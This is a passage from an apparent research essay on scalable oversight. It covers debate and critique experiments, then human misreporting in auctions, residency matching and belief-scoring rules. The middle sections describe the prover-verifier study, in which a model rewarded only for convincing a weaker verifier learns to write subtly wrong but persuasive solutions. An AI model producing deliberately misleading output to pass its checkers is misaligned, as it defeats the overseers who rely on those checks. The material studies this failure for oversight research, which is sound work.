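Checking can help a great deal. If a checker corrects four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole answer is right 82% of the time. If three people instead do each step independently and the majority decides, the whole answer is right about 86% of the time. But if all three misread a passage for the same reason, voting won't correct the mistake.

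Checkers also reject correct steps. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument. A flawless 20-step argument then passes only 36% of the time. A liar needs just one false step. If the checker misses that step 20% of the time, her argument passes about 8% of the time, because the checker must also approve the other 19 steps. The honest argument still passes nearly five times as often as the dishonest one. A check can therefore reward honesty and still not be useful, because it rejects most true answers.

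### A game with one malicious expert

Ought first had people split tasks into pieces and do the pieces, but interesting tasks required an extremely large number of them. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the resulting game. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the full review. Two experts who had read it gave her different answers, and neither could falsify a quotation. One expert was honest, and the other's job was to trick her into accepting a plausible wrong answer.

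The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to pick between the experts' answers to it and could ask more questions. The process ended only when judges began choosing answers without asking anything.

Ought hadn't shown that the game worked reliably, and gave no win rates. It had expected people to develop good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but many found tactics that suited only these rules and music reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question and picked the wrong answer, so Ought planned to give the same piece to several people and have them vote. In one game, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. To finish sooner, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, an approach that depends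 on the malicious expert's cooperation.

Participants also hid jokes in their malicious answers. A player who cared only about winning would have had no reason to do that.

### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought then dropped the open-ended questioning and had experts write complete arguments in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that might undermine each step.

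Each judge saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations for and against it. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with about four steps each.

The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates. One strict rule rejected a claim if roughly the lowest estimate for any step was below 23%, and it passed 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. A looser rule required about three quarters of each step's judges to think the step was more likely true than false, and it passed 12 true claims and 9 false ones.

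If an expert earned $10 whenever her claim passed, she would earn an average of $4.17 for a true claim and $0.40 for a false one under the strict rule. Under the looser rule, she would earn $5.00 and $3.60. Honesty earns more under both rules, but the gap under the looser rule could be due to chance. Ought chose the strict rule after seeing the data because it performed well, so the gap under that rule might be much smaller with a new set of claims.

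The strict rule would also reject more true claims as arguments get longer. If 42% of true claims survive about four steps, a sound step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim that needed 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

Ought couldn't show that splitting the argument had helped. Judges' accuracy was 69% with the split version and 65% when they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it but no subclaims, and Ought couldn't tell whether that difference was real. Some judges in the split version also had up to 600 characters to read instead of 400. Judges did need the evidence, since people who saw a claim without any guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims.

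In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed the looser rule, judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one expert claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quoted the review's words about "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Both quotations were genuine, but the critic had meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The second expert could reply only with short quotations, so she couldn't point out that nothing in the evidence mentioned high school, and no short passage corrected the false impression. Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps that supported false claims.

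Honest experts lost partly through their own mistakes. In eight of the 12 cases in which the looser rule rejected a true claim, they had chosen an ambiguous claim or built a weak argument for it. Other true claims were hard to prove with short quotations. For example, a critic may make it clear over two paragraphs of description that she likes a film without ever saying so.

Ought listed several limits of the experiment. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the study, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited the format. All the claims stayed close to the text, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. The experts may also have been less skilled at defending false claims than true ones. They wrote false claims because the experiment needed them, and Ought describes no reward for experts who fooled the judges or for judges who spotted a bad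 step.

### Judging a critique of a critique

Having someone else look for errors first can also simplify a judge's job. A reviewer may find it hard to check a long proof but easier to decide whether a colleague's objection to line 12 is right. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports experiments on whether judging keeps getting easier as people add rounds of critique.

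The 32 participants were graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. In the next round, people read two of those critiques and gave their own answer. They could see everything from the earlier rounds, so unlike Ought's judges, they had more to read each time.

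Later rounds use more people's work, so a comparison is fair only if the simpler methods get the same amount. The researchers did this by letting people at each earlier stage vote. Each of the five tests had 64 questions.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | Vote of critiques, equal effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
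| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques were much more accurate than single answers, but at most four percentage points more accurate than a vote of critiques, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 64. A third round, tried on two of the tests, raised accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, about four and three points above the best vote. The work also got quicker in some subjects. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from about 18 minutes for an answer to 10 for a critique of critiques, while in mathematics it hardly changed.

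The same people then judged answers and critiques written by AI models on two tests where the models outperformed them. On an English exam, people working alone got 34% right, and the larger model got 66%. When people read two of its answers, they got 67% right. Adding more rounds had mixed effects, and in three of the four combinations of test and model, people were less accurate after reading the third round than after the second. In ten of twelve comparisons, they beat the average accuracy of the AI output they were judging, though often by only a few percentage points.

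Nobody in these experiments had a reason or instructions to lie. The wrong answers were honest mistakes, which tend to differ from person to person, so a critic comparing two answers could often find a correct one. When the researchers tested AI critics, one model was right 98% of the time when both answers were correct, 56% when one was, and 1% when neither was. If human critics share even part of this weakness, two liars who agreed on a story could mislead them far more than two people making separate mistakes.

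The annotators' guidelines encouraged accuracy but put clear reasoning first, and they don't mention payment for finding errors. The results therefore show that extra rounds can filter out some honest mistakes, but they don't show how often honest strategies win.

### Solutions written to mislead

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an AI model to mislead. The model, called the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. The researchers randomly assigned the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, its reward was highest for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did so. The prompt for the sneaky role asked for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

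After each round of training, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest ones. This required knowing the correct answers, which a supervisor wouldn't know for a truly hard question.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In an early one, the arithmetic is wrong in almost every line. A later one is for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of paint to cover 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need 2.875 gallons and should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons and makes each flatmate's share $100.

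Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. In the main experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgments about whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge, and eventually almost unintelligible.

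But the main experiment contained no sneaky solutions. Half of the solutions were wrong, but the wrong ones from the helpful prover were failed attempts at a right answer. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute per solution. They caught a fairly large share of the sneaky solutions, but a smaller share in later rounds. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues suspected that practice or tiredness had affected the results. Tiredness could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made people better at spotting flaws.

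### When the only reward is for being believed

The prover didn't choose its role in those rounds, but the researchers also tried a version without roles, in which they rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. This is closer to a debater who picks her own side. The prover started out fairly good at the problems, but training against weak verifiers eventually led it to write wrong solutions that were convincing. The researchers stopped each round once fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. New verifiers trained on those solutions generally took longer to fool, and some weren't fooled during a full training run. Whether the prover played honestly depended on how good the checker was, as in Ana's debate. In the pilot, people were no better at judging this prover's solutions after three rounds than after one.

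Kirchner and colleagues paid the human checkers for completing the task and never told them whether they had judged correctly, so the checkers had little to gain from being accurate. A bonus for accuracy would help, but less so if errors are rare. Suppose a checker gets 10 cents for each correct verdict and 5% of steps are wrong. She earns an average of 9.5 cents a step by approving everything unread and 10 cents by reading perfectly, so careful reading is worth half a cent. When half of the solutions are wrong, as in the main experiment, the same bonus would make careful reading worth up to 5 cents a solution. Checkers may therefore be more vigilant in an experiment with that many errors than in a workplace where most of the work is honest.

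## Do people tell the truth when no lie can pay?

In a debate, a player does better by being honest only if the judge sides with the truth often enough, and the players may not know whether she does. Economists study games without this uncertainty. Under strategy-proof rules, reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy, so a misreport can never lead to a better outcome than the truth. Yet in several well-known experiments, between about a quarter and three quarters of reports were untrue.

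### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows what a bidder who values the item at $10 gains or loses with three different bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $8 | She bids $10 | She bids $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | gains $3 | gains $3 | gains $3 |
| $9 | $0 | gains $1 | gains $1 |
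| $11 | $0 | $0 | loses $1 |
| $13 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If the item is worth $10 to her, bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and $12. If that bid is $11, she wins, pays $11, and loses $1. Bidding $8 instead of $10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $8 and $10, and then she misses a profit. Bidding $10 is never worse than any other bid, so it is her dominant strategy.

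In laboratory auctions, the experimenter tells each bidder how much money the item will bring her, and can then check whether she bids that amount. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Kagel, Harstad and Levin, 1987) compared sealed bidding with an English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Sealed bidding produced higher prices, although in theory both should produce the same price. In the English auction, bidders overbid for a few rounds and then settled on the dominant strategy.

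In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran sealed auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. The bidders' values ranged from $0 to $28.30. In groups of five, 67% of bids were more than five cents above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it, and 6% were lower. In groups of ten, 58% were too high.

Experience helped very little. Only 2 of the 21 bidders finished with five or more rounds in a row of bidding exactly their value, and bidders didn't learn to stop overbidding after losing money. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a later analysis of the same data, found that overbidding stayed equally common over time but that the amounts varied less, as if people were learning to bid like each other. Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders’ Experience with Pricing Rules*, also found that overbidding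 persisted, though people who had first bid in an English auction came closer to bidding their value. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), where bidders paid to take part, between 17% and 29% still overbid in the later rounds.

Most overbids do no harm. In Kagel and Levin's groups of five, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so any one bidder lost money in only about 5% of auctions. The average cost is also tiny. If four rivals bid truthfully and a fifth bidder adds a fixed amount to her value, her average loss per auction is:

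(amount added)² / (2 × $28.30)

Overbidding by $1 costs a bidder about 1.8 cents an auction, and overbidding by $2 costs about 7 cents. A truthful bidder in such a group earns an average of 94 cents, so an overbidder would need a long series of auctions to notice that she was earning less.

### Ranking schools and hospitals

The other well-studied case is deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches students to schools and new doctors to hospitals. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and a computer applies to her first choice for her. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, as many as it has places for, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A full hospital can drop someone it was keeping if it prefers a later applicant. The places become final when the rejections stop.

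Suppose a student ranking hospitals prefers City to Lakeside but lists Lakeside first because she expects City to reject her. This misreport can't help her and could hurt her. If City would have rejected her, her chance at Lakeside is the same either way. If both would have accepted her, she ends up at the hospital she likes less.

People misreport under this procedure too. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early laboratory experiment on school choice (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) as evidence that some strategy-proof rules lead to much more truthful play than others.

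Laboratory participants may be careless when the rules are unfamiliar and the prizes are small. *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) therefore tested 1,714 American medical students within days of the deadline for ranking hospitals in the real match. The students ranked five fictional programmes that paid gift cards of $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, with $5 for anyone left unmatched. The researchers told them that the standard matching procedure would apply.

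Even so, 23% of the students submitted a list that was out of order or incomplete. About two thirds of these students only changed the order, and most of the others only left programmes out. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any such list reduced her expected earnings, although it often didn't change what she actually earned. Students with truthful lists earned $22.80 on average and the others $18.20. Misreporting explains only part of that gap. The experimenters had given each student a random test score that affected where she could match, and students with low scores earned less and misreported more often.

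Nobody can observe applicants' true preferences in the real match. Rees-Jones, in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools, and 17% said their own list was not truthful. Only 5% said they had misreported for strategic reasons. The gift-card experiment suggests that these answers are somewhat informative, since 33% of the students who admitted misreporting in the real match also misreported in the experiment, compared with 23% of the others.

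Another approach is to look for lists that hardly any real preference could explain. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) does this for applicants to psychology graduate programmes in Israel. Some applicants asked not to receive funding, although it came with no obligations. The market-design blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020) calls this probably the first evidence of systematic misreporting in such a labour market, and suggests confusion may be a cause.

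These counts can be too low, because a list that puts an applicant's second choice first can look like an honest one. An earlier paper on the Israeli match, *strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, makes this point and adds that surveys also underestimate misreporting. It compared survey answers with the lists people had submitted and found that fewer people admitted to an obvious misreport than had made one.

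The counts also include harmless cases, since someone who wouldn't have won a scholarship loses nothing by refusing it. This may matter for Shorrer and Sóvágó's study of college applications in Hungary. Rees-Jones and Skowronek report that relatively affluent students there were more likely to give up a chance of a scholarship for no benefit, which left more of the money for students who needed it.

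### Making the best move obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that people do better in strategy-proof games when the rules are obviously strategy-proof, meaning that they give every player an obviously dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever the player has to choose, its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of doing something else.

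The sealed-bid auction fails this test. The worst result of bidding $10 is to win nothing, while the best result of bidding $12 is to win at a price of zero and gain $10. To see that $10 is still the better bid, a bidder has to consider the possible rival bids separately and notice that if her rivals bid zero, she gains the same $10 with either bid.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. If a bidder values the item at $10, dropping out gains her nothing at any price. At $6, she can't do worse than that by staying in until $10, and at $11, she can't do better by staying in. She can see what to do without thinking about her rivals.

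Li compared the sealed and clock auctions, with 18 groups of four students in each. The second-highest bid sets the price, so he measured how far that bid was from the second-highest value. In the sealed auction, the average gap was $8.04 over the first five rounds and $4.99 over the next five. In the clock auction, it was $3.19 and then $1.77. The sealed bidders improved with practice, but their errors in the later rounds were still larger than the clock bidders' errors in the first five.

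He found a similar difference when people chose among four cash prizes. In one version, they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each player in turn the highest prize on her list that was still available. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. With lists, 36% of games ended in a different allocation from the one truthful play would have produced, compared with only 7% when players took turns.

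Many of the mistakes in the lists were harmless. Players submitted a wrong list 29% of the time. If the wrong lists had been spread randomly across games, about 75% of games would have contained at least one (1 − 0.71⁴), roughly twice the share that ended in the wrong allocation.

But clock and sealed-bid auctions differ in more than one way. A bidder in Li's clock auction could also watch the price rise and see her rivals drop out. Zhang describes an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) that separated these features. It added a passive clock auction, in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a rising price settle the auction. Bidders can't act while the clock runs, so the best bid is no more obvious in Li's sense than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

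The passive clock alone removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed and clock auctions. Letting people bid live, which is what makes the best strategy obvious, accounted for another 12%, which wasn't statistically significant. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40%. But live bidding had a clear advantage in the first few rounds, so Li's theory may describe beginners better than people with a little practice.

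Zhang argues instead that the clock works because it leads bidders to compare bids one step at a time. Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50, bids must be in whole dollars and nobody wins a tie. Her best bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $5, she only has to think about a rival bid of $4, but to see that it is better than $7, she has to think about rival bids of $4, $5 and $6. Zhang acknowledges that better feedback could be the reason the passive clock helps. He also reviewed other experiments and judged that both obviousness and step-by-step comparison seem to help, though sometimes only slightly.

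Designers can't always make the best move obvious. Deferred acceptance produces stable matches, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the match they got. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that no obviously strategy-proof rules can guarantee stability. Organisers who want stable matches therefore have to rely on applicants understanding the rules.

### Explaining the rules

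If people misreport because they don't understand the rules, better instructions might solve the problem. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this with 542 people. In each of ten paid rounds, participants ranked four cash prizes and competed for them with three computerised players. The rules were always those of deferred acceptance, but each participant received one of five descriptions.

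One group read the traditional description, which explained the procedure step by step. Two groups read a "menu" description, in which the other players' rankings determine which prizes a participant can obtain, and she gets whichever of those she ranked highest. Her own list can't change the menu, so she has no reason to misreport. One of these two groups learned exactly how to work out the menu, and the other learned only that there was one. A fourth group read a plain-English version of the textbook definition of strategy-proofness, and a fifth learned almost nothing about how the process worked. None of the descriptions included advice to rank truthfully.

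| Description | Average score on a test about strategy-proofness | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| Traditional procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the full procedure | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the procedure | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the procedure works didn't help people see why telling the truth is the best strategy. After learning the traditional description, 76% of participants could work out a complete allocation without a mistake on their first try, yet they scored about the same on strategy-proofness as people who knew almost nothing. The short menu description worked better. Of the participants who learned it, 28% scored at least 17 out of 18, compared with 2% of those who knew almost nothing.

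The short menu description had a smaller effect on what people did. It raised truthful rankings from 48% with almost no information to 59%, a difference of 11 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 19). Even with the best description, people misreported in about two rounds out of five.

Most participants who scored above about 75% to 80% on the test ranked truthfully in 80% to 100% of rounds. Those with lower scores did so about half the time, however low their score was. This suggests that partly understanding the rules helps little. But people weren't randomly assigned to understand the rules, and they took the test after playing, so some of the pattern may reflect other differences between them. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the descriptions, which had a smaller effect.

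People who knew almost nothing about the rules still ranked truthfully 48% of the time. Random ordering would produce a truthful list only 1 time in 24. Many people seem to rank options by preference without knowing whether this is wise, so truthful behaviour is weak evidence that they understand an incentive.

### Why people misreport

Confusion explains most of these results, but much of it is a specific wrong belief rather than guesswork. Gonczarowski and colleagues asked participants five true-or-false questions about how to earn the most, such as whether a person might sometimes have to rank the best prize second. More than half of those given the traditional description got all five wrong, which someone guessing at random would do only about 3% of the time. These participants believed they had to adjust their rankings to the competition, and the most common misreport was to swap the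 first and second prizes.

That belief is sensible under other rules. In some school-choice systems, a student rejected by her first choice loses her chance at her second. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays her own bid, bidding one's true value guarantees zero profit. People who have learned to be strategic in such settings may remain so where lying can't help them.

Other evidence also points to confusion. In the medical students' experiment, those who did better on a reasoning test ranked more truthfully, and those who took advice from the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully. But the students chose whether to seek that advice, so the 12-point difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

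Distrust has less support as an explanation. 97% of the same students trusted the organisers to run the match honestly, and the few who didn't were not significantly more likely to misreport. Most students didn't trust each other to submit truthful lists, but this made no difference either. Students who trusted the hospitals to judge applicants fairly were five points less truthful. In an auction, a distrustful bidder should bid too low, because a dishonest seller could invent a rival bid just below hers and make her pay almost everything she offered. Kagel and Levin's bidders bid too high.

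Some economists suspect the cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A student who puts a popular hospital first may start to hope for it and then feel its rejection as a loss. Listing a safer hospital first would spare her that disappointment, so it might not be a mistake. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested a version of this by asking a random half of their students, just before they submitted their lists, where they expected to match. The question had no detectable effect, though a single question may have been too weak a reminder. Loss aversion also doesn't easily explain overbidding, since a bidder can lose money in a second-price auction only by bidding above her value.

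Kagel and Levin thought it unlikely that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since bidders in English auctions learn to drop out at their value, and winning should be just as enjoyable there.

Small penalties help explain why overbidders don't learn, since adding $1 to each bid costs them less than two cents an auction. They are a weaker explanation for why people misreport in the first place. Li repeated his prize-ranking game as a single round with prizes of up to $15, twelve times as much as before. When players submitted lists, 40% of games still ended in the wrong allocation, close to the 44% in the first round of the original experiment. Players who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

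In a study by Gonczarowski and colleagues, participants misreported their preferences even when the truth was sure to win them the best prize. In some rounds, a participant could see that she had the highest priority for the prize worth most to her, so listing it first would guarantee that she got it. Participants still put another prize first in 34% of these rounds, compared with 40% of all rounds. The incentive seems to have had some effect, but much less than it would have had on someone who understood it.

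### From preferences to arguments

Bidders and applicants report their own preferences, which they know without research, and a fixed formula then decides what they get. Debaters make claims about the world to a judge who may believe false ones, so they have an additional reason to doubt that honesty is their best strategy.

Even in auctions, the result depends on people knowing their own values. EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, notes that English and second-price auctions stop being equivalent when several bidders are estimating a value they partly share. In an English auction, these bidders learn about the value from when the others drop out. Debaters are closer to these bidders, since each may learn something about the true answer from the other's arguments.

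A misreport in these experiments is also barely a lie. Someone who bids $12 for an item worth $10 to her doesn't deceive anyone in a way that matters, and Gonczarowski and colleagues deliberately avoid calling the dominant strategy "truth-telling". A debater who defends a false answer, however, is trying to mislead someone. People who dislike lying may therefore be more honest in a debate than their understanding of the incentives would suggest, but auction experiments can't measure how much more.

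Debaters could still misunderstand the incentives, as bidders do. In Ana's ten-dollar debate, honesty is a dominant strategy whenever q is above one half, but it is obviously dominant only if the truth always wins. At q = 0.9, an honest debater may get nothing and a liar may get $10. To see that honesty is better, Ana has to compare the odds separately for an honest and a dishonest opponent. Under the debate rules that penalise fragile arguments, an honest debater with a sturdy argument and an accurate judge doesn't need this comparison, because she always wins.

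An experimenter who tells debaters the honest win rate should therefore check that they understand how it affects their earnings. The experimenter could ask each debater which answer would earn her more if her opponent lied, and which if her opponent told the truth. Without such questions, the experimenter couldn't tell debaters who ignored the incentive from those who read the win rate and drew the wrong conclusion.

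## Do people report their beliefs honestly when they are scored?

Players in an oversight game often have to report what they believe, whereas bidders and applicants report what they want. Judges in several debate experiments stated how confident they were, and in prover-estimator debate, Bob's only task is to assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims. Small distortions in these figures can compound. If an estimator cautiously gives 90% to each of ten independent subclaims that should get 98%, the implied chance that all ten are true falls from 82% to 35%.

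Economists use scoring rules to pay people for the probabilities they state. Under one of the most popular rules, people in theory earn the most by reporting honestly, and experimenters can truthfully tell them so. Yet in a well-known experiment, participants reported less honestly when they saw exactly how the rule determined their pay.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Suppose a judge has to state the probability that a debater's answer is correct. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui proposed in 2013, her report determines her chance of winning a fixed prize. If she reports r, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is correct and 1 − r² if it is wrong. If she really believes the probability is p, her overall chance of winning is:

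p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, so she does best by reporting r = p. A misreport lowers her chance of winning by the square of its size. If she believes 0.2 and reports 0.3, her chance falls by 0.1², or one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8.

The older quadratic scoring rule, from 1950, uses the same formula as the binarized rule but pays the score in money. A report of 50% then earns three quarters of the full payment whether the answer is right or wrong, so a judge who dislikes risk may report 50% instead of her true belief, accepting a lower average payment in return for certainty. Under the binarized rule, she gets either the prize or nothing, so an honest report is best for her as long as she wants the highest chance of winning.

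She must also combine her own belief with the chances on offer in the way the formula does. Healy notes in his lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, that experimental evidence from outside scoring rules mostly goes against this assumption. He also shows that every other rule that rewards people with chances of winning a single prize penalizes small misreports less than this formula does around at least one belief.

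### Two tests of whether a rule works in practice

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) introduced the idea of behavioural incentive compatibility and proposed two conditions for it. First, information about the incentives should make people more truthful. Second, when people choose directly among the payments on offer, without stating a belief, most should pick the one that is best in theory. A rule could meet both conditions even if many people still misreported.

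An experimenter can't recognise a false report without knowing what the participant believes, so Danz and colleagues told participants the probability they would have to report. In each of ten rounds, undergraduates in Pittsburgh learned how likely it was that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, for example two chances in ten. They then had to state that likelihood, with an $8 prize at stake, and any other figure counted as a false report.

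About 60 people took part in each of five versions of the experiment. In every version, the instructions said, truthfully, that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group received only this advice. Another could also see their chance of winning with each urn for any report they considered. A third had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A fourth started with only the advice but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The last group read a short description of the payment procedure without any numbers.

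| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the likelihood was 50% | False reports at other likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Advice and a description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Advice and full numbers | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
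| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Giving people full numbers nearly doubled the rate of false reports, so the rule failed the first test. Half of the people given only the advice reported the right figure in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those given full numbers. With full numbers, false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average and didn't become rarer with practice.

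The numbers seem to have made misreporting look attractive even though it lowers the overall chance of winning. Suppose the red urn has an 80% chance of being in play. A participant who reports 70% instead of 80% lowers her chance of winning by five points (from 96% to 91%) if the urn is red, but raises it by fifteen (from 36% to 51%) if the urn is blue. Because red is four times as likely, her overall chance of winning falls by one point (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1). One participant explained that a report of 50% would win the prize "75 percent of the time regardless of which urn was selected". When red has an 80% chance, that report lowers the overall chance of winning by nine percentage points compared with an honest report, an average loss of 72 cents.

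When the likelihood wasn't 50%, people given the full numbers moved their reports towards the middle 28% of the time and towards the nearer extreme 17% of the time. With the calculator, both figures were about 17%. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports at these likelihoods to difficulty in combining the chances, and 38% to the task itself, since people misreported at that rate even without the numbers. The rest came from some other effect of the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge. People who disliked risk were no more likely to misreport.

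Hedging explains the feedback group's reports less well. In the group's last two rounds, only 9% of reports at the uneven likelihoods had moved towards the middle, while 28% had moved towards the nearer extreme. These participants may have been responding to earlier results, since a more extreme report would have given them a better chance of winning whenever the likelier urn turned out to be in play.

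The rule also failed the second test, in which 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets that offered the same odds as the scoring rule. They knew that the red ticket in their pair would count with a probability of 20% in one decision and 30% in the other. Nobody asked them for a belief or told them which choice was best. When the probability was 20%, about half picked a more evenly balanced pair than the best one and another fifth picked a more lopsided one, so at most 30% picked the best pair. The same calculation gives at most 43% when the probability was 30%.

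### What happens to beliefs that nobody supplied

Danz and colleagues also tested the payment rule on a task that takes more thought than repeating a known figure. Participants revised their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn in play. People shown the full payment numbers were more than 15 points from the correct answer in 33% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups. They were also four times as likely as those given only the advice to answer exactly 50% when the correct answer was moderately high or low.

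The researchers then repeated an earlier study of gender and competition, in which people solved addition problems and estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. The analysis included 142 people. Among those who received only the advice, men estimated their chance of winning at 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. Among those who saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. An experimenter who had shown everyone the numbers might have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

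The same distortion could hide a benefit of debate. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved about 29% of the way to 50% when the true figure was 20% or 80%. If a debate raised judges' confidence in the correct answer from 50% to 80%, judges who misreported this way would say 71%, so the measured improvement would be 21 points instead of 30.

A human estimator in prover-estimator debate might have the same habit and give nearly certain subclaims probabilities that are too low, which is also how a dishonest estimator attacks a sound argument. But that game scores estimators by a different formula, and nobody seems to have tested whether people would misreport their probabilities under it.

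### How well the finding holds up

Most of the evidence still comes from the original team. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular ways of paying people for their reported beliefs discourage truthful reports. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in a report for the Institute for Replication, confirmed the pull towards the middle, but they reanalysed the original data rather than testing new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test with 140 people at a conference, using the known odds of the British national lottery. Only eight took part, and he has posted no results.

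Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the original comparison between the binarized rule and the older quadratic rule, and their findings again supported the binarized rule. That result is compatible with the criticism, since the better of two rules can still produce many false reports. When Danz and colleagues tested the quadratic rule online, it also failed their first condition. At likelihoods other than 50%, showing participants the full numbers raised the share of false reports from 26% to 39%.

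Some independent evidence supports doing without incentives altogether. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that people made larger errors under the binarized rule than when their pay didn't depend on their answers. The rule also took them more time and effort, and skill at reasoning about probability didn't reduce the errors. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, an earlier online comparison by Burdea and Woon, also found that a flat fee was the quickest method. But Healy and Kagel note that answers without incentives are noisier and more often default to figures such as 50%.

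These positions may be compatible. When an experimenter has supplied the belief, reporting it honestly takes no effort, so a flat fee can work well. A judge who has to read a long debate to form a belief worth reporting may need a reward for reading it.

### Simpler instructions and simpler questions

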